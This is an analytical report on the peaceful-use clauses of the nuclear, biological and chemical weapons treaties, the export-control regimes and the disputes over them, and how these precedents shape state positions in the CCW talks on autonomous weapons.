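# Peaceful-use clauses and export controls as precedents in the autonomous weapons debate

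## What the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties promise about peaceful use

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss rules for such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. These rules could also affect countries that want AI and robots only for farms, ports and hospitals, because autonomous weapons and civilian products share many parts. The cameras, processors and navigation software that let a drone follow a row of crops also let it follow a vehicle, and a government that tries to keep them out of weapons may inadvertently keep them from civilian buyers too.

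Dual-use technology means goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Governments control it mainly through export licences, which a company must get from its own government before it ships a listed item abroad. Supplier states agree on common lists in informal groups called export-control regimes, but each state still decides on its own licences. Two of these groups are the Australia Group, for chemical and biological goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and related technology. Many developing countries complain that both hold back their development.

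The complaint rests on the peaceful-use clauses in the older treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Each treaty's clause protects or promotes civilian use of a technology whose use in weapons the treaty restricts. How much a country can demand under a clause depends on how the clause is worded.

### Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from ever acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts. Countries without the bomb feared that the treaty would also leave them behind in reactor technology, and Mexico proposed in 1967 that states able to help should have a duty to do so. Diplomats usually call the outcome a bargain. As BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* describes it, the non-nuclear states renounced the weapon for good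 and accepted inspections of their civilian programmes in exchange for a right to peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

Paragraph 1 of Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), begins, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right". This wording preserves an existing right rather than creating one, and it stops anyone from reading the rest of the treaty as taking that right away. The right covers research, production and use of nuclear energy, and it belongs to all parties "without discrimination". The purposes must be peaceful, and the activity must conform with Articles I and II, which forbid passing on or acquiring nuclear weapons.

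Under Article IV(2) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Parties able to do so must also help develop those uses, with regard for the needs of developing areas. The paragraph names no product, quantity or price. An importer can argue that "undertake" is binding, while a supplier can argue that "fullest possible" leaves room to refuse a sale that looks dangerous.

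No court or agency hears complaints under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites under Article III to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, but it has no power over a supplier that refuses to sell. A buyer that has been refused can raise the matter at the treaty's review conferences, which normally meet every five years. These conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, so the supplier can block any finding against itself.

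### Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) borrowed much of this language. The Soviet Union and its allies put a cooperation article in their 1971 draft. A group of non-aligned states, including Brazil, then asked for a further duty to cooperate in developing and applying biological discoveries, and met little resistance. Most negotiators were concerned mainly with the ban itself.

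In a single sentence, Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and gives them the right to take part in it. Its second paragraph, as quoted in UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance*, requires governments to carry out the convention "in a manner designed to avoid hampering" economic and technological development. "Undertake to facilitate" suggests that a rich state should actively help, whereas "avoid hampering" means that it should not interfere. From the 1980s the Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up mostly of developing countries that negotiates jointly in UN disarmament bodies, increasingly relied on the reading that calls for active help.

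The article requires only that the purposes be peaceful. Unlike NPT Article IV, it does not refer to the articles that ban the weapon, though those bind every party anyway.

The BWC has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The treaty's wording does not limit complaints to weapons work, so a state could in theory complain of a broken promise under Article X. Any of the five permanent members could veto a resulting resolution. The first complaint to the Council under the treaty, which Russia brought in 2022, concerned alleged weapons work at Ukrainian laboratories.

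Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to develop a standing mechanism for cooperation under Article X. One delegation blocked a proposal for it in December 2024, according to *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025), CBW Events' report on the talks that followed. Under the models with the widest support, the mechanism would help states find partners and money but would not rule on whether a supplier had wrongly refused a licence.

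### Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, has the most detailed peaceful-use clause of the three treaties. Developing countries pressed for it in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, because they wanted membership to free them from restrictions on the chemical trade. Paragraph 1 of *Article XI* (as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) repeats the BWC's language about hampering development but replaces "peaceful purposes" with "purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The treaty defines that phrase elsewhere, and it also covers protection against chemical weapons and some law enforcement.

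Paragraph 2 gives members the right to research, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals. It also goes further than either older treaty by addressing trade barriers directly. According to Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an account from within the treaty's organisation, members may not keep restrictions among themselves that would impede trade in the field of chemistry for industrial, agricultural, medical or other peaceful purposes. Members must also review their national trade regulations to bring them into line with the treaty.

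That rule forbids only restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Without this qualifier, it would seem to forbid export licensing between members. An exporter that refuses a licence because it suspects a weapons programme can argue that its other obligations required the refusal, and the rule then does not help the buyer.

The CWC does have an institution where parties can raise disputes over Article XI, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It has inspectors, an Executive Council of 41 members and a conference of all 193 parties. These bodies can discuss a dispute and recommend a settlement, but none of them can order a government to grant a licence. The case can go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides consent.

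| | NPT Article IV | BWC Article X | CWC Article XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Non-nuclear states; Mexico proposed the duty to help | Soviet bloc; non-aligned states widened it | Developing countries |
| Right | Research, production and use of nuclear energy | Taking part in exchange of equipment, materials and information | Making, acquiring, trading and using chemicals |
| Duty on suppliers | Facilitate exchange; help if able | Facilitate exchange; avoid hampering development | Facilitate exchange; drop trade restrictions that conflict with the treaty |
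| Condition | Peaceful purposes; conformity with Articles I and II | Peaceful purposes | Purposes the treaty does not prohibit |
| Enforcement | No body rules on complaints | Security Council, subject to veto | OPCW can recommend, and cannot order a sale |

### The duty not to help

Each treaty also contains a duty that can conflict with its peaceful-use clause. NPT Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to assist or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to seek such help. Article III bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless inspections cover the material. It also requires that inspections avoid hampering peaceful nuclear work. BWC Article III prohibits helping anyone acquire biological weapons, and CWC Article I does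 the same for chemical weapons. The OPCW calls the task of upholding the ban while promoting trade "a very delicate balancing-act".

Suppose a company applies to export a fermenter, a steel tank for growing microbes. According to the application, the buyer wants it for vaccines, but the same tank could grow anthrax. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention favours the sale if the purpose is peaceful, while Article III forbids it if the purpose is a weapon. The two articles do not contradict each other in law, because they apply to different situations, but the licensing officer has to decide which one applies without knowing the buyer's purpose for certain.

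Suppliers also have a standing reason for caution, whatever the treaty promises. An official who wrongly approves the fermenter may have helped to arm someone, while a wrong refusal harms a laboratory in another country. This explains why importers want someone other than the supplier to judge refusals.

### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons avoid part of the problem through the general purpose criterion, which bans a material or technology according to its purpose, so that peaceful uses stay lawful. Armies killed with phosgene gas in the First World War, for example, and chemical companies now use it to make plastics. Banning phosgene by name would close the plastics plants, but leaving it out of the treaty would permit a proven weapon.

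Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a purpose the treaty allows and their types and quantities fit that purpose. A factory may lawfully hold phosgene to make plastics, but the phosgene counts as a chemical weapon if it is loaded into an artillery shell or if the stockpile far exceeds what the factory could use. This definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, which a list of chemicals could not do.

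Governments use the CWC's three schedules, or lists of chemicals, to determine which chemicals to declare and how to control trade in them. As Rautenbach and Kumar point out, the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use, is in Schedule 1. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with 30 days' notice to the OPCW, and no country may hold more than a tonne of them in total. Phosgene is in Schedule 3, with chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Members may sell it to countries outside the treaty if the buyer's government certifies the end use, names the end users and promises not to pass it on.

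The CWC leaves the civilian chemical industry free to use chemicals for peaceful purposes, but with a good deal of paperwork. This freedom is workable because declarations and inspections provide a way to establish what the chemicals are for. Article I of the BWC applies a similar test of purpose to germs and toxins, but the treaty has no inspectors, which leaves more of the judgement to each exporter.

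The NPT, by contrast, bars non-nuclear states from having a particular object, the nuclear explosive device, even for peaceful blasting such as digging a canal. The plants that produce the explosive material remain lawful under inspection, and the longest-running dispute about Article IV concerns one kind of plant.

### Iran and the right to enrich

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use or to the about 90 per cent that a bomb generally needs.

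In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), a working paper for the NPT's members, Iran argues that Article IV covers every peaceful nuclear activity, including enrichment. It cites the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences, in which all parties agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel. It adds that allegations alone of non-compliance cannot limit a state's rights. The Non-Aligned Movement has also backed a right to a full national fuel cycle.

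In a statement to an earlier review conference, which New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* reproduces, the US delegation stressed that the right applies only to peaceful work that complies with the treaty's bans. It called "spurious" some states' claims that others were wrongfully blocking their legitimate programmes. On this reading, a government cannot claim the protection of Article IV while it hides nuclear work from inspectors. Defenders of the reading also note that the article never mentions enrichment, and that a right to develop a technology does not entitle a state to a particular machine from a particular seller.

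The early record supports Iran's claim that the treaty allows enrichment. William Foster, who led the US arms control agency during the negotiations, told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II so long as it stayed under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections. In 1995 the parties also tied the right to peaceful use to safeguards, agreeing that states should exercise it in conformity with Article III, the safeguards article, as well as Articles I and II. The IAEA's governing board has since found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Article IV probably does protect enrichment, and a serious safeguards breach probably weakens the claim to it, but the treaty does not settle how serious the breach must be, how long the effect lasts or who decides.

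In practice, the Security Council decided the question by ordering Iran to suspend uranium enrichment in 2006. Such an order is binding under the UN Charter, however Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is read. The Council lifted its sanctions after the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. Britain, France and Germany triggered the sanctions' return in 2025, a step that Iran, Russia and China reject as void.

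The dispute contributed to the failure of the NPT Review Conference that closed in New York on 22 May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the US delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna publicly accused Washington of forcing Iran to abandon an "inherent right" to the fuel cycle. The conference president never put the document forward for adoption, and the conference became the third review conference in a row to end without adopting one.

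The contested sentence concerned weapons, which Article II already bars Iran from acquiring. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), other disputes, including those over North Korea and Ukraine, might have wrecked the meeting anyway. The failure should therefore not be treated as a judgment on Article IV, but the parties did lose a chance to agree on how to interpret it, and the next review conference is not due until 2031.

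Even the UN Secretary-General has misstated what the NPT says about enrichment. On 5 December 2026, with the United States and Iran at war, António Guterres proposed that Washington accept Iranian enrichment and Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and said that the NPT allows civilian enrichment up to 3.75 per cent. The treaty contains no such figure, as *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* in The Jerusalem Post notes. The 2015 deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and Iran had since enriched to nearly 60. Iran's mission in Vienna replied the next day that no binding instrument sets a ceiling, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The mission is correct about the NPT. The 2015 cap, the only number that ever gave the condition in Article IV a practical meaning for Iran,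 came from a separate negotiation 47 years after the treaty.

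## The dispute over export controls on developing countries

Most disputes over peaceful use concern ordinary trade. A vaccine laboratory orders a fermenter, or a factory orders a chemical, and the supplier's government refuses the export licence or takes months to decide. Many developing countries believe such refusals break promises made in the biological and chemical weapons treaties.

China renewed the complaint on 4 December 2026, after the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that abusing export controls and building a "technological iron curtain" had no popular support (万 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, for the state news agency Xinhua). Cuba, Iran and Venezuela often make the related charge at BWC meetings that US sanctions, which they call "unilateral coercive measures", keep medical and biological supplies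 from them in violation of Article X. Diplomats argue about sanctions and export controls under the same heading, although sanctions punish a government and export controls screen particular sales for weapons risk.

Critics of export controls say that the supplier groups are closed clubs, restrict countries that have joined the treaties and complied with them, and give refused buyers no way to appeal. They direct these criticisms mainly at the Australia Group.

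### How the Australia Group works

UN investigators looking into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that materials and equipment for the weapons had come from several Western states. Australia, 14 other countries and the European Commission responded in 1985 by agreeing on a common list of chemicals to control. They added biological goods in 1991 (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Five lists now cover chemical ingredients, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens.

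Each member writes the lists into its own law, and its licensing officials weigh the risk that a buyer will divert a listed item to a weapons programme. Under catch-all rules, they can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect such a use. A government that refuses a licence notifies the other members, who agree under a "no undercut" policy not to approve an essentially identical sale without first consulting that government.

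The Australia Group's arrangements are not legally binding. Members decide by consensus, and Australia is the permanent chair. After its June plenary in Paris, the Australia Group (2026) repeated that all participants keep sovereign control over licensing and judge proliferation risks for themselves.

### The three grievances and the suppliers' replies

The group's admission rules give some support to the charge that it is a closed club. An applicant must belong to both the BWC and the CWC, run an effective export-control system, and make, export or tranship the listed goods. Every member must also agree to admit it. A country that only imports these goods therefore cannot join, although it has the most reason to complain about refused exports. Since 2007 the group has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018.

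Suppliers reply that membership would not help a refused buyer much, because members do not vote on each other's licences. The lists are public, and any country can declare that it will follow them, as Kazakhstan did in 2015 and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025. These adherents get briefings and assistance but no vote, and Brockmann suggests that some governments see this as second-class membership. Most countries that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of the Australia Group's lists. Suppliers therefore answer the complaint about licences better than the complaint about rule-making, since many countries now apply lists they had no part in writing.

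The objection to controls on exports to treaty members in good standing goes back to the CWC negotiations, when non-aligned states argued that Article XI would rule out barriers to the chemical trade. Suppliers answer that the same treaties forbid them to help a weapons programme. They can also cite Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to have effective export controls. The resolution strengthens their case for having controls, but it is chiefly meant to keep weapons from terrorists and does not require states to adopt the Australia Group's lists.

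The suppliers' better argument is that treaty membership does not prove good conduct, because a country can join and still cheat. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme while a party to the BWC. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and in May 2026 the head of the OPCW reported a significant find of munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former Syrian government had never declared.

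It is less clear how far suppliers may go in refusing exports. The Australia Group's guidelines commit members not to impede trade that "could not contribute to CBW [chemical and biological weapons] activities or terrorism". Almost any fermenter could contribute to such activities, so the guideline, read literally, gives very little protection to a buyer with an ordinary civilian order. The group's secretariat sets a narrower test in a description of its work for a guide to export rules. Under that test, members refuse an export only if they have "particular concern" about diversion, which gives the same buyer good protection. Each government chooses how strictly to apply the guideline and the test.

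The critics' factual claims about appeals are largely correct. An exporter can challenge a refusal under national law in some supplier countries, including Britain, but the foreign buyer has no international body to appeal to. Members keep their exchange of refusals confidential, so the buyer may never learn why the sale was refused or how to resolve the problem. Under the "no undercut" policy, one government's doubts can then spread to other suppliers, although they are only required to consult and can still approve the sale.

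Several developing countries have proposed a body under the BWC to settle disputes over refused exports. Suppliers object that it would take security decisions away from national governments, and that a body working by consensus would weaken controls. A government that refuses a sale because of a secret source would also struggle before any tribunal, since it cannot easily defend the refusal in front of the buyer.

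### The pledge of 1992

In August 1992, as the CWC negotiations were ending in Geneva, the Australian ambassador Paul O'Sullivan committed the Australia Group's members to reviewing their export controls in light of how the convention was carried out. Their aim was to remove the controls for parties that fully complied with it. The commitment helped win over developing countries that were reluctant to accept a treaty while the controls stayed in place.

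When the convention took effect in 1997, the members kept their common lists, arguing that the controls were consistent with the treaty and helped implement it. Critics have ever since cited the pledge as one that suppliers made to get a treaty and then dropped.

The suppliers had promised only to review the controls with the aim of lifting them. They set no deadline and limited the promise to countries in full compliance. No body had the task of certifying compliance for this purpose, so each supplier could decide for itself that a country had not met the condition. It is hard to prove that the suppliers broke the pledge as written, but a developing country that had expected the controls to end could reasonably feel misled. The lesson for later negotiators is that a promise to lift controls needs a deadline and someone other than the supplier to judge whether the conditions are met.

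### Export controls and the failed BWC protocol

The same dispute arose in the talks on a protocol to the BWC, a supplementary treaty that would have added declarations and inspections to the convention. BWC members agreed in 1994 to start the negotiations and made cooperation under Article X one of the four main topics. That year, China and other states called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties. They reasoned that inspections would show which members were complying, and that controls among those members would then serve no purpose.

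Suppliers would not give up their controls in exchange for inspections they did not fully trust. The Non-Aligned Movement also wanted a Cooperation Committee to oversee Article X, and delegations argued over whether it could assess how well each country met its obligations or prescribe new measures. Others proposed bringing export controls under the convention, with a procedure for disputed refusals.

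In July 2001, the United States rejected the chair's draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. Its main objections were that the inspections would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and company secrets. It also feared damage to existing export controls. The quarrel over Article X probably made a deal harder by using up time and leaving both camps dissatisfied with the draft, but it did not by itself cause the collapse, since a draft without any cooperation article would still have faced the American objections to inspections.

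### The attempt to build a cooperation mechanism

No comparable negotiation followed until the 2022 BWC review conference. Its members decided to "develop with a view to establishing" a cooperation mechanism, as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). They left the details to the working group, which operates by consensus and reports to the next review conference in 2027. According to CBW Events, agreement on strengthening Article X was key to passing the whole package in 2022.

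After one delegation blocked a deal in December 2024, negotiators kept working from a design by Canada and the Philippines. Under this design, a steering group of 20 countries would run the programme, with a voluntary trust fund and extra staff. An advisory group open to all members would hear their concerns about Article X. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement had earlier proposed a stronger body, closer to the Cooperation Committee of the 1990s.

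By the end of a session in December 2025, delegations had agreed on about half of the draft report. They took up transfer refusals again in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes refusals as probably the most challenging issue, with importers wanting to contest them and exporters wanting to keep the final decision. The chair asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for a compromise, and India and Norway led separate talks on sanctions and trade restrictions.

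Delegations agreed on a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers after the drafters recast it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. The phrase is not new. A paper from the BWC Seventh Review Conference in 2011 had already reiterated that members should not use Article III, which bans helping weapons programmes, to restrict transfers consistent with the convention. The compromise therefore restated an old understanding, and one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open.

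Funding was also disputed. India pointed out that the trust fund had begun as a charge on all members and had become voluntary in the search for consensus. The United States then opposed contributions from anyone other than member states, which would exclude the European Union. The Dutch delegation warned that the Netherlands was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. These disputes did not divide rich countries from poor ones in the usual way, and neither did the objections to the draft as a whole, which had come mainly from Iran and Russia.

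At the close of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, but all of these agreements lapse if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, as warning that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were privately wondering whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so developing countries would lose their main source of leverage.

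The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to last five days. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still had no dedicated mechanism for cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The Australia Group's members support the mechanism, which doesn't threaten their export controls because its current design gives nobody power over licensing decisions. If it is created, it may bring poorer states real benefits, but a buyer who is refused will still have no way to appeal.

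### China's resolutions at the United Nations

China took the complaint to the General Assembly in 2021, where no supplier has a veto. It was the first arms control measure China had proposed at the UN in 30 years, according to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021). The draft declared that every country has a right to trade equipment, materials and scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. This goes further than the treaties, which give such rights only to their members and only in the fields they cover.

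The Assembly adopted the resolution in 2021 and passed versions of it again in 2022, 2024 and 2026, each time by vote. The voting in the first three rounds, which Brockmann sets out, shows how closely positions followed membership of the supplier group:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 Australia Group countries | Against or abstained | Against or abstained | Against or abstained |
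| Argentina (member) | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| India (member) | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Kazakhstan (adherent) | In favour | In favour | In favour |
| Chile (plans to adhere) | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

Kazakhstan follows the group's lists voluntarily, yet it backed a text that many governments read as an attack on the export-control regimes. Its votes suggest that a country can accept the need for controls and still object to how suppliers run them. Guo said the 2026 resolution had again passed with a high vote, but gave no count.

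Brockmann, Bromley and Maletta analysed the resolutions for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in December 2024. In a later paper that draws on this analysis, Brockmann attributes the resolutions' wide support to the range of grievances they covered. Some governments resented sanctions and others resented particular licensing decisions, and China presented all of these as complaints about export controls. He also sees the debate as a symptom of the rivalry between the United States and China. China also has export controls, including on rare earths, and its interest in advanced Western technology differs from that of a poor country short of laboratory equipment. But the grievances are older than the rivalry, and China could not have won the votes without them.

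General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and these have not changed any supplier's law. In the 2026 text, the Assembly urges states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their own international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). Suppliers already maintain that their controls meet those obligations, so they can accept the rule and keep refusing the same sales, as they can under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

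### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, followed CoCom, the committee through which Western governments had kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia was a founding member of the new group, but China is not a member. The arrangement's stated purpose is to prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms. It has one list for weapons and another for dual-use goods such as electronics, computers, sensors, lasers and navigation equipment.

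Members report certain refusals to one another, but they have not adopted a "no undercut" policy. A member that approves a sensitive sale that another recently refused must report the approval afterwards but need not consult first. A refused buyer therefore has a somewhat better chance of finding another supplier.

That buyer has a much weaker legal position. States have not banned tanks, fighter aircraft or military drones in general, so countries did not give up these weapons in return for civilian technology. The Wassenaar lists are not based on a treaty with a peaceful-use clause. The members promised in their founding document not to impede "bona fide civil transactions", but they made this promise only to one another, and an outsider cannot invoke it as a treaty right. A government that cannot buy a navigation sensor has to argue from fairness, development or trade law. This helps explain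 why China's resolutions assert a general right to peaceful technology, which would cover goods that no disarmament treaty mentions.

Russia's membership has created a different problem since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Brockmann describes the regimes that include Russia as increasingly bogged down, and sees governments turning to controls they adopt alone or in small groups, including for AI. Importers may find a patchwork of national rules harder to follow than the regimes' published lists.

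### India's move from critic to member

India spent decades criticising the supplier groups as discriminatory before joining the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. At its fortieth-anniversary plenary in Sydney, the Australia Group (2025) thanked India for sharing its export-control practices at a session that Singapore attended as a guest.

Suppliers treat India's accession as evidence that the groups are open to any country with serious controls and that a developing country can see the value of joining. Critics can reply that few developing countries could follow India's path. India had become a large producer of chemicals and medicines and a valued partner of the United States, which campaigned for its entry, and it joined while remaining outside the NPT. China, a far larger exporter, is still outside both groups.

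India's conduct since then does not fully fit either account. It has applied the rules and explained them to others, but it did not join most of the Australia Group in voting against China's resolutions. In the BWC talks of August 2026, it helped broker the text on trade restrictions and asked that any verification arrangements treat all parties equally. Membership seems to have changed India's view of whether controls are useful more than its view of whether the system is fair.

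### What the numbers can show

The Australia Group's secretariat says the controls have "only a minimal impact" on total trade in the goods concerned, but gives no figures. Some official figures do exist, such as the European Commission's yearly data on dual-use licensing, in which refusals are a small share of decisions. This supports the suppliers' claim that licensing is a check on trade that seldom amounts to a ban.

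A low overall refusal rate can hide a heavy burden on particular countries. Suppose suppliers decide 1,000 applications in a year and refuse 20, a rate of 2 per cent. If 15 of those refusals concern one country that accounted for only 30 applications, that country has lost half its orders. A proper test of the complaint would need data on refusals by destination and by type of goods, and on how long each decision took.

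It would also need to count sales that never reached a licensing office, which official refusal statistics omit. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with 48 diplomats and other experts, found sharp disagreement about the scale of the problem. Several interviewees called the claims of refused transfers exaggerated and pointed to data showing very few refusals related to sanctions. One independent expert described serious obstacles to getting supplies for medical research. Others explained that companies may avoid a sanctioned country, even where the law exempts medical goods, because the sale is not worth the paperwork or they fear offending a government elsewhere.

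Interviewees across regions and income groups broadly supported export controls themselves. Some from the Non-Aligned Movement even said that controls make trade easier by reassuring the seller that the buyer's country manages the risks. The sample was not representative, and 13 delegations declined to take part. Still, the interviews suggest that opposition to controls as such is weaker than it appears in public debate, and that secrecy and uneven treatment are more serious grievances.

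Trade research also gives some support to the suppliers' position. Brockmann cites a growing body of work in which countries that adopt comprehensive controls appear to gain economically because exporters of advanced technology trust them more. However, these countries may already be richer or better governed, which would make the controls look more beneficial than they are. The studies also measure what a country gains by adopting its own controls, whereas the complaint is about what a country loses when another country's controls block a purchase.

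## How states and campaigners use these precedents on autonomous weapons

### The 2019 guiding principle

In 2019, the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, talks and policy measures "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of intelligent autonomous technologies. The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017, agreed on the principles by consensus, and the text lists no sponsor. Russia had raised the point in a 2017 working paper, where it objected to any work on these weapons that would restrict people's freedom to benefit from autonomous technology. The group, then under an Indian chair, put a similar sentence about civilian research into its report that year.

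The 2019 principle echoes the "avoid hampering" wording in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention but is much weaker. Article X is binding law and also contains a duty to facilitate exchange, whereas the principle is a political statement against interference and contains no such duty. A country therefore could not use it to ask for a sensor, a dataset or a training course.

The principle also applies only within the CCW. Governments usually restrict technology exports outside the CCW, so the principle does not cover the measures that importers complain about most. But unlike Article X, it applies to discussions as well as measures, so a delegate can invoke it against a proposal that states have not yet adopted.

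Governments explained their positions more fully in 2024, after the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) contains and summarizes their submissions. France wants the preamble of any future agreement to reaffirm all eleven principles, which would include the peaceful-use principle without making it an obligation. Sweden also wants the principles to guide the talks, but says that peaceful uses of technology fall outside the CCW's scope. If Sweden is right, the convention should not restrict civilian robots, but it is also poorly suited to promising access to them.

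### China, India and Russia on peaceful use

China makes the most direct legal claim, warning that blanket bans or restrictions would undermine states' legitimate defence and "even their right to the peaceful use of these technologies". Treaty supporters' proposals help explain this worry. A group of mostly Latin American, African and Asian states has proposed a new CCW protocol that would prohibit the design, development, transfer and use of autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. A ban on design could affect ordinary research, because a laboratory that trains software to recognise vehicles may not know who will use it. If the protocol defines these weapons loosely, cautious suppliers may refuse to sell the software.

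Supporters of new rules answer that few governments are asking for a blanket ban. Most favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. New Zealand, which wants a binding treaty, says a blanket ban on autonomous weapons would not be constructive. Luxembourg adds that nobody should take prohibition and regulation as an attempt to hinder innovation. These replies address China's objection to sweeping rules, but they do not settle how a narrower ban would treat software with both civilian and military uses.

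China is open to a legal ban on weapons it classes as "unacceptable". It has proposed five defining features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to act beyond what people expect. Such a ban would pose little danger to civilian technology, but it would not cover most autonomous weapons, because few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off.

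India is concerned more about reputation than law. It told the United Nations that emerging technologies can transform efforts to reduce poverty, particularly in developing countries, and that governments should avoid stigmatising these technologies. Even without legal restrictions, stigma could lead banks to refuse to finance a drone company or universities to turn away foreign robotics students. Some medical suppliers are similarly cautious about dealing with sanctioned countries.

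New Zealand makes the opposite prediction about public opinion. It argues that if governments set no suitable limits and the weapons prove devastating, the damage to the "social licence" for AI in general may be irreparable. Neither country offers evidence for its forecast. New Zealand's is perhaps more plausible, since a massacre by an autonomous weapon would probably turn more people against AI than a treaty clause would. India's warning still matters for how negotiators word a ban, because a text that condemned "autonomous systems" in general would invite the reaction India fears.

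Russia says that a working definition of autonomous weapons should not allow a reading that limits technological progress or undermines research in "peaceful robotics and artificial intelligence". Finland's submission contains a practical answer, which is to regulate uses that break the laws of war rather than the technologies themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise defines an autonomous weapon by what it does to targets, so a warehouse robot does not meet the definition, regardless of the chips it contains.

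Russia rejects defining autonomous weapons by their functions alone. It sees no convincing grounds for new limits on these weapons and says existing highly automated systems need no special restrictions. A well-drafted guarantee for civilian robotics is therefore unlikely to win Russia's support for a treaty. The guarantee might matter more to China, which accepts that some autonomous weapons should be illegal.

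### Egypt and the Non-Aligned Movement

Egypt wants a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons and objects to export controls that single countries out. Egypt says international initiatives on military AI, some of which began outside the United Nations, must not introduce "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" or "any type of discriminatory export controls", and must not replace a treaty.

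Some states fear that voluntary guidelines and export controls could let the strongest military powers keep their autonomous weapons while limiting what others can buy, whereas a ban would bind all states. Egypt blames the slow progress in the Geneva talks on some states' belief that they can maintain an absolute advantage in autonomous weapons. It also asks for help in building developing countries' capacity, which is closer to the active duty in Article X than anything in the 2019 principle.

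The Non-Aligned Movement (2022) had taken a similar position two years earlier, in a working paper of August 2022. It called for a binding instrument under the CCW with both prohibitions and regulations, and said that voluntary measures could not replace it. It also wanted negotiators to consider the technology gap between states. The paper does not mention peaceful uses or export controls.

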